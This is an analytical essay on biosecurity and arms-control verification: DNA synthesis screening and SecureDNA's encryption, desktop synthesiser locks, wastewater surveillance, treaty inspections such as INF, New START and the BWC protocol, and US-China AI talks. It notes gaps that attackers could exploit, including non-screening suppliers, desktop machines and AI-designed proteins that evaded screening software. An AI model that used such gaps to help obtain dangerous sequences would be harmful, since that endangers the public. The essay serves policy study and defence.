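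Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. Some suppliers also ask the customer's local biosafety officer whether the laboratory may work with the organism. In ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US health department recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer.

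A reviewer with biological training must then interpret the match, because many matches are innocent. Dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives, and laboratories routinely use some fragments that came from regulated viruses. If the reviewer is still not satisfied, the supplier refuses the order and may report it to the authorities. Gammack notes that the process costs suppliers money, delays some customers and occasionally loses sales.

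The length of the pieces that the software compares also matters. Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), American suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units that the letters stand for (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The framework scheduled a cut to 50 nucleotides for October 2026, and the policy that replaced it that November also uses 50. Checking shorter pieces leaves fewer gaps, but it can also produce more matches that someone has to investigate.

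### How SecureDNA screens an order it cannot read

Conventional screening can expose a customer's sequence, which may be a valuable trade secret, and a detailed list of hazards, which could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, tries to keep both confidential. Its designers come from the United States, Europe, Israel and China, and include Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption. They took no government money, to stay neutral between countries.

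The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long. It turns each piece into a code with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to reverse. The database holds hazardous sequences in coded form too, so a computer can compare the codes without reading either sequence.

Ordinary hashing is too weak to hide the orders and the hazard list. There are 4^30 possible sequences of 30 letters, or about 10^18, and hardware that hashed a trillion per second could try them all in about 13 days. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key to the calculation and keeps it on separate key servers, so that neither the supplier nor the database has it.

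The supplier still has to get its pieces coded without showing them to the key servers. It does this by "blinding" each piece. In simplified form, let h be the hash of a piece, k the secret key, and b a random number that the supplier chooses and keeps to itself. The supplier sends h^b. The key servers raise this to the power k and send it back, and the supplier removes its random number:

((h^b)^k)^(1/b) = h^k

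The operators of the key servers see only h^b, which looks random. The supplier gets h^k without learning k and sends it to the database, which stores the hazards in the same form. If h^k matches an entry, the order contains a hazardous piece. The key servers also limit how many pieces anyone can have coded in a given time, so an attacker cannot try every sequence.

Anyone who held the whole key could still decode everything, so SecureDNA splits the key among several servers using a method that Shamir invented in 1979. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can do the calculation together, but two servers' shares reveal nothing about the key. The method relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. The servers replace their shares regularly, so an intruder would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

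The database then accepts the order, accepts it with an alert, or denies it, and sends the supplier a signed and dated receipt. An inspector could later use the receipts to check that the supplier had screened its orders, without seeing what its customers had bought. The database operator does learn how long each order is and which hazard an order matched, and may notice that two customers ordered the same piece. The supplier still knows the sequence, because it has to make the DNA.

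Scientists can add a newly discovered threat to the database without the people who run it or the servers learning what the threat is. In the version that Baum and colleagues describe, all the entries were public, so this ability to keep entries secret had not been used. A secret list would bring back the recursive oversight problem, because outsiders could not check whether every entry belonged on it. Unlike the target of a secret wiretap, a wrongly refused customer would at least know of the refusal and could complain.

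Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of real orders from American, European and Chinese suppliers. It flagged just under 1% of the genes and would have denied about 0.4%. Every gene it would have denied came from a listed hazard or a close relative, so none of those matches was random. But there is no sign that any of the customers meant harm, so from their point of view all the denials may have been false alarms.

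Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 initial denials a day worldwide, or fewer than 36,500 a year, far below the 5 million false alarms in the earlier example of testing every adult. Most denials would be easy to resolve. A laboratory with permission to study a virus can attach an electronic exemption to its order. Its biosafety officer, who holds a certificate from a national authority, signs the exemption. The national authorities get their own certificates from the foundation, and a government may not want a private Swiss body at the top of that chain.

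Most screening systems, including SecureDNA, look for sequences that resemble known hazards, but AI tools can now design proteins that work like natural ones and have different sequences. A 2025 study in *Science* found that several screening programs missed some of these designs, and their developers then largely patched the gaps. Baum and colleagues expect better design tools to undermine screening gradually. They suggest logging the tools' designs so that screeners can add dangerous ones to the database. This would be more intrusive, because it would monitor what biologists design as well as what they buy.

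### Suppliers who do not screen

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that the group's members account for 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Because this is a share of DNA rather than of companies, it gives little indication of how easily an attacker could find a supplier outside the group. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and points out that companies that skip screening may win business from those that screen.

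*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 of 100 companies screened and 72 of those 80 would spot a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA at the first attempt. If he kept trying, he would eventually succeed, but there would be a 72% chance that a company had flagged him first.

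Those odds help only if companies report the orders they refuse and the police act on the reports. They also depend on the buyer not knowing which companies are lax. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to keep attackers unsure which companies would let an order through. That makes public accountability difficult, because customers, journalists and other governments cannot press careless companies to improve without knowing which ones they are.

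Many suppliers would like the law to require screening. In an open letter to Congress in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make DNA, also signed. Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial interest in making their rivals pay too, though this does not make their argument wrong. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks.

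### DNA printers in the laboratory

A desktop (or benchtop) synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Some researchers buy one for that reason, to protect trade secrets. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), an outside review, notes that a malicious buyer could avoid SecureDNA by buying a machine for less than $50,000 or by ordering from a laboratory that does not screen.

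The machine then becomes the scarce input. Its manufacturer can check who buys it and add a lock that prevents printing until a screening service has approved the sequence. Baum and colleagues found that a $50 computer was fast enough to run SecureDNA's software for such a machine. Privacy-preserving screening is particularly useful because a customer who bought the machine to keep sequences secret would object to sending them to a stranger in readable form.

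Locks on new machines would not secure the many already in laboratories, and a skilled owner might remove the lock. An inspectorate could register the machines and visit them, much as the chemical inspectorate visits plants, but it would have to visit ordinary laboratories. This would be manageable with a few thousand machines, but if they became cheap enough for every school to have one, they would be as hard to monitor as household printers.

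### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening that takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New desktop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

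Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of complying. A later administration can also revise the rules without approval from Congress.

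In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays what three American biosecurity experts told *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but thought that determined buyers could still exploit the length limit and the fact that each supplier sees only its own orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take back old machines, and that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. No improvement in screening would stop people from using those other methods instead.

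Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate's version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026.

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the European Union. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. Suppliers that sell only in their own countries would not be covered.

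The new American policy affects few people compared with bulk interception, but it creates records. Suppliers must keep theirs for at least eight years, and verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, the open letter to Congress also asked for detailed records of who bought what, so that investigators could trace a weapon to its source. A readable archive of these purchases would reveal a good deal about companies' research plans, and the police could later want it for other purposes.

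Baum and colleagues propose instead that suppliers store only the coded form of each order, while trusted parties hold the old keys and release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for the pathogen in question while learning little about the other orders. The scheme would work only if the trusted parties agreed in advance on what counts as a catastrophe and refused to release the keys for anything less.

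### Looking for pathogens in sewage and air

Supply checks miss an attacker who needs no synthetic DNA or finds a careless supplier, and they do nothing about natural epidemics. Gronvall also wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those defences work better with early warning, and health agencies can get some by testing sewage, because infected people shed traces of many viruses before they see a doctor, and some never see one.

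In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in sewage samples from a London treatment works that serves about 4 million people. Nobody had reported a case of paralysis, and the health authorities did not know who was infected. They could still respond by offering a vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine.

The London laboratories were looking for polio. A test for one known pathogen is cheap and sensitive but can't detect a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads a large random sample of all the genetic material present, so it can find a virus nobody was looking for. Its weakness is that most of the material comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in ten million belonged to a new virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would expect to find about 100 from the virus. If only a hundredth as many people were infected, it would expect to find one, and would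 have a 37% chance of finding none. With infections doubling every three days, the outbreak would take about 20 days to grow from the lower level to the higher.

Air sampling can detect a release before anyone falls ill. The American BioWatch programme has run samplers in large cities since 2003 and tests their filters for a short list of agents. By the end of 2014 it had signalled a possible agent about 150 times, and none of these signals came from an attack. Some came from harmless soil bacteria related to the listed ones. Sequencing could help distinguish the two, but with filters collected once a day, a warning would still come only hours after the release.

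Sampling sewage or air is close to Garfinkel's ideal, because it can detect a pathogen without identifying anyone. But the samples also contain human DNA. In 2023, University of Florida researchers who had set out to study wildlife and pathogens reported recovering human DNA from river water, footprints on a beach and the air of a room. Some of it was good enough to show a person's sex, ancestry and genetic risk of disease.

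The risk depends heavily on how many people share a sample. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they could tell whether a known person's DNA was in a mixture even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. At the London treatment works, an average resident would contribute about 0.000025% of the human DNA, far below that level. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of a single dormitory, tested all 311 people there and found two infected. An average resident of that building would contribute about 0.3% of the human DNA, which is above the level in Homer's experiment. Identifying someone from sewage would still be harder than in that experiment because the DNA is damaged.

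Laboratories can use software to delete human sequences before storing the data, and many already do. A law setting a minimum number of people per sampling point would add a protection that does not depend on the software, because it would bar officials from moving a sampler up the pipe towards a single household.

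## The case that states will not accept verification that works

A government can order its own companies to screen DNA orders or register chips, but unless a rival admits inspectors, it must rely on satellites and spies to learn whether the rival's companies do the same. Sceptics of arms control expect rivals to refuse inspectors wherever the stakes are high. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued this in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute that draws on Gray, mocks the idea that hostile governments would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington often overlooks violations to preserve an agreement. If the sceptics are right, better sensors and cryptography will make little difference, because the obstacle is political.

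Arms control is rare. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

### Good enough for one side, safe enough for the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms, when doing so could often preserve the same balance of power for less money. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

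One argument is that states refuse effective verification because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating and safe enough that the inspecting state gains more by keeping the agreement than by exploiting what it has learned.

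A made-up example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement saves each of two rivals 10 units a year, which could be billions of dollars. A state that cheats gains 30 if nobody notices and loses the 10 if it is caught. If d is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

30 × (1 − d) ≤ 10 × d

so d must be at least 75%. Suppose also that each inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding a violation, and that it reveals military secrets worth 2 units to the inspecting state. That state will keep the agreement only while the secrets are worth no more than the 10 units it saves.

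| Inspections a year | Chance of detecting a violation | Value of secrets revealed | Good enough? | Safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 6 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 67% | 10 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 79% | 14 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 89% | 20 | Yes | No |

Deterring cheating takes at least seven inspections, but the host can safely allow only five, so no agreement is possible even though both states would benefit from one. If the host covered its secret equipment so that each inspection revealed only 1 unit, any number from seven to ten would work. Better satellites would also help. If satellites alone had a 50% chance of catching a violation, adding four inspections would raise that chance to about 80%, and the host could safely allow four.

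In Coe and Vaynman's full model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. However tempting cheating was, the inspected state could keep granting more access until cheating was almost certain to be detected. This result assumes that each government knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but real governments often don't.

### Empty cupboards and presidential palaces

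Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain opposed such inspections, though it wasn't hiding forbidden weapons. Its stocks of war material had run low, and ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

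Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason, with worse consequences. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspections of presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraqi officials discuss whether further inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

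The Iraq case is strong evidence that the trade-off exists, because it rests partly on what Iraqi leaders said in private. It also departs from the model, because the Americans did not understand what Iraq feared. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three groups of cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races and does not show that the trade-off caused 40% of the failures to stop them.

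Like Vaynman and Volpe's framework, the theory predicts that inspections will be hardest to accept for activities that resemble civilian work and at sites that hold other secrets. It also predicts a worse trade-off when the armed forces run the sites or the host is secretive in general. Inspectors would learn fewer secrets at an American data centre that belongs to a company and appears in the financial press than at a Chinese military one, so terms that Washington considers safe might alarm Beijing.

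### How much certainty is enough

Even a safe inspection leaves some chance of missing a violation, and somebody has to decide whether that chance is acceptable. Daley takes this problem from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that instruments can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but that whether verification is "adequate" is ultimately a political judgement.

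Daley's example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Daley, each government based its number on how much doubt it was willing to accept, and neither number came from a technical expert.

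If there had been 50 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, three randomly chosen inspections would have had about a 50% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven about an 81% chance. But a government cannot calculate whether a 50% chance is enough to deter a rival. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary. It did not ban underground tests, and the superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

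Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. They assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters of the ban stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide every other trace. The evidence did not settle the matter, so both sides could cite genuine science.

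Better instruments later reduced the doubt but did not end the dispute. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over verification. The treaty's network of stations has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but the treaty has never come into force.

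### Why better analysis could mean less access

Daley argues that AI could cause these old problems to make each other worse. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a compute threshold before it starts. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work.

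Better software can extract more information from the same monitoring reports. A series of reports of "no violation" may, when combined with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements, show when a laboratory is preparing a new model. The host also has to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI systems to analyze data that the monitor stores today. It may therefore provide less data.

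When the inspecting state gets less data, it has more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid of spying. A technical improvement in monitoring can thus shrink the range of agreements both sides would accept.

The steps in Daley's argument are plausible, but he supports them with reasoning and historical analogy rather than measurements of how governments respond. The strength of the effect will depend on what the monitor can learn. His main remedy is "filterability", a requirement that the system keep the compliance answer separate from everything else and let the host check what information has left the site. He calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

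He also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A government that expects a short lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to give its rival any warning, and better monitoring technology would not change that.

### Thirty-one agreements compared

If danger alone determined how strictly states verify an agreement, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest rules. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this on 31 agreements in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

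1. the number of verification mechanisms;
2. how deep inspectors' access goes;
3. whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them;
4. how many phases of a weapon's life the rules cover;
5. whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
6. provisions on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other sensors.

The first two features counted most and the last two least. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions.

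| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet ground-based missiles of intermediate range | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.8 |
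| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arsenals, so they had equal reason to demand inspections and equal ability to insist on them. Agreements among many countries tend to have weaker rules, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

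The ranking supports the sceptics' view that politics matters, but it is a rough measure. The team produced it at a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weights itself, though readers can change them with an online tool. Some of the scores are odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Iran deal does not fit the explanation based on equal rivals, because Iran was much weaker than the powers it negotiated with. The scores also rate rules on paper, not how many violations anyone caught.

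### Lewis's case against a treaty on AI and biology

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers proposals for an international agreement against AI-made biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He argues that an agreement would need a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban missile crisis created in 1962, a consensus among all the main parties that they must act on it, and a small number of participants, because each new one makes agreement harder. Lewis finds the first two conditions missing, since neither Russia nor China seems willing to discuss the risks of AI seriously. He also expects Europe and perhaps India to want seats, which would make agreement harder.

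He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China took care to propose limits that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not rule out agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, along with disarmament and stability, among the aims states have pursued in arms control. It shows that the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

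Lewis also claims that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to control that they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. Fear of infecting its own side may restrain a government, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Some of his history is also wrong. He says nobody has used a biological weapon except at a salad bar and in a subway car, but the Tokyo subway attack used nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and someone mailed anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. His example of a mistaken accusation, the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, also concerned suspected chemical weapons, though it does support his point that satellite pictures and soil samples from outside a factory can mislead. The United States has been reluctant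 too, not just Russia and China. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What sceptics would rely on instead

Without a treaty, a government can still use its own intelligence services, which need no other country's permission. These services have sometimes done very well, as when they found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. But they missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and they understood Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, only after an insider defected.

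Deterrence, the threat of retaliation, works better against governments than against individuals, and it requires the victim to know who attacked. It took 13 years for a Russian president to admit that the military was responsible for the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. In AI, American officials also count on staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may deter China but also gives it a reason to catch up.

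National laws can require DNA screening or restrict chip exports, and allies can coordinate these laws. VOA reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Such laws do not bind China, and export controls give it an incentive to build its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count.

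Vaccines, air filters and secure computer networks work no matter who the attacker is. They reduce the damage without monitoring people, so they are the least intrusive of the four options, though they may come too late or cost too much.

The sceptics' programme could involve as much surveillance as a treaty, or more. An inspector follows published rules about where to go and what to record. An intelligence service seeking the same information from outside the country may intercept communications in bulk, including those of people who have nothing to do with weapons. A state that refuses inspectors protects its sovereignty and secrets, but its residents may lose some privacy to foreign spies as a result.

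### Inspectors at the missile factory

The best evidence against the sceptics is the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Many of the INF missiles were on trucks and could move at night, so each side had to let the other's inspectors onto its territory.

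In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant and devised a sensor for its exit. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman think the new procedures and a new view of the risks made a severe trade-off mild.

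The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the INF Treaty. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and their counterparts lived beside one in Utah. The START treaties then extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide what it looked like.

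These missile inspections show that bitter rivals can accept foreign officials at some of their most sensitive sites. They also had little effect on privacy, because they mostly involved soldiers and factory workers. But missiles, unlike fermenters and AI chips, are large, few and purely military, so inspectors could count warheads without learning any of the host's commercial secrets.

The treaties' later history is less encouraging. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. Sceptics could cite that delay as an example of the reluctance they complain of. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and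 the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Its inspections had worked technically, but that did not save the treaty once relations collapsed.

Vaynman draws a more hopeful lesson from the INF Treaty, arguing that adversaries become more willing to try intrusive verification when political change makes them unsure of each other's intentions. In 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Strong monitoring may make it worth negotiating with an enemy that might keep its word, but not with one that is certain to cheat. If she is right, an opportunity could come suddenly, and governments would benefit from having inspection methods already tested and ready.

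### Washington and Beijing after Shenzhen

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI but not about inspecting it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help if one country's AI system broke into the other's infrastructure and the first country needed to explain that this was not an attack. But one investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. VOA reported that the channel was not yet operating as of 16 November.

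Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military action by itself.

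Neither government has announced limits on the development of AI, a compute threshold or any right to monitor the other's chips and data centres. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a more ambitious outcome, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks list any guardrails. The promise about military decisions also has no known means of verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. To check it, an inspector would have to examine how the other country's armed forces give orders, which is among the last things a government would show a rival.

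The technological rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

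Cold War diplomacy also began with communication. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles, which they checked by satellite, without inspectors. They admitted inspectors to missile sites only in 1988, 25 years after the hotline agreement, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long for states to accept inspections.

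## Whether biology can be inspected without exposing laboratories

Governments have been trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1991. They commissioned an expert study, negotiated a draft of about 200 pages and rehearsed inspections at working vaccine plants. Foreign inspectors have also searched for weapons programmes in Iraq and Russia. These efforts show how much inspectors can find, and how many secrets unrelated to weapons they might learn.

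### The VEREX study and the draft protocol

In September 1991 the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some can be done from a distance, such as declarations, satellite pictures and surveys of scientific publications. Others require access to the site, for example to interview staff, audit records, check key equipment or take samples.

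The experts considered how well each measure could distinguish banned from permitted work, how much it would cost, and whether it might expose commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure could establish compliance, but some combinations could be useful. For example, a declaration that a plant makes animal vaccine proves little by itself, but inspectors have several chances to notice a contradiction if they can compare it with the plant's sales records, the size of its fermenters and its employees' accounts of their work.

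Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. By 2001 the negotiators had two drafts, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. One was a "rolling text" that still contained the delegations' competing proposals. The other was a "composite text" in which Tóth tried to settle the disputes with his own compromises.

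The composite text would have created an inspectorate and required members to submit annual declarations of their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites that worked with listed pathogens or toxins. Small teams of inspectors would have visited declared sites, many of them chosen at random, with two weeks' notice. They could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide, and the host would have decided how much they saw.

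The inspectorate could also have investigated a suspicious outbreak or a suspected facility. A majority on the organisation's executive council would have had to approve a facility investigation, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it.

### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not catch violators and would endanger trade secrets and American biodefence. The United States also worried about its export controls, which some delegations wanted to loosen. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

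American doubts about routine inspection outlasted the Bush administration. The Obama administration also set the protocol aside, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reported. The Biden administration made the fullest version of the argument in *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023). It argued that tens of thousands of facilities have relevant equipment, organisms or skills, and that inspectors could visit very few of them and would struggle to judge what the work there was for. A government that wanted biological weapons, it said, could make them in a small, ordinary-looking building that it never declared.

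If 20,000 facilities were relevant, inspectors making 120 visits a year would reach each one about once in 167 years. But the protocol would have required declarations only from sites that met certain criteria. If 1,000 sites were declared, inspectors could visit each about once every eight years.

Supporters of the protocol wanted visits to keep governments honest in their declarations, though they did not expect a two-day visit to uncover a weapon. With visits in place, a violator would have to maintain a convincing cover story or move the work elsewhere. If a government hid a site it should have declared, the omission would itself be a violation, which investigators could prove without proving what the site was for. This argument is weaker for laboratories too small to meet the criteria for declaration.

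PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, opposed routine visits because a trained visitor might learn a production method from the equipment and its settings. Samples are a particular risk in biology because a few living cells on a swab could be enough to regrow an organism that a company spent years developing, whereas a trace of a chemical product does not give a competitor the means to make it. Drug companies also feared that neighbours and investors would take a visit from weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

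Supporters replied that drug companies already open their plants to safety regulators, who see much more than the protocol's visitors would have seen. The comparison is only partly fair, because American regulators do not usually bring officials from rival countries with them. Supporters had the better argument about reputation, since a random visit implies no suspicion, whereas the investigations PhRMA was readier to accept start with an accusation.

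The American chemical industry had supported an inspection treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, a few years earlier. Its trade association helped work out the confidentiality rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join, and the industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable incentive to accept inspections.

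Biodefence agencies feared that declarations would reveal which pathogens their vaccines and detectors could not handle. In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* disclosed several secret American projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. In another, the Pentagon had used equipment bought on the open market to set up a small plant in Nevada that made a harmless relative of anthrax.

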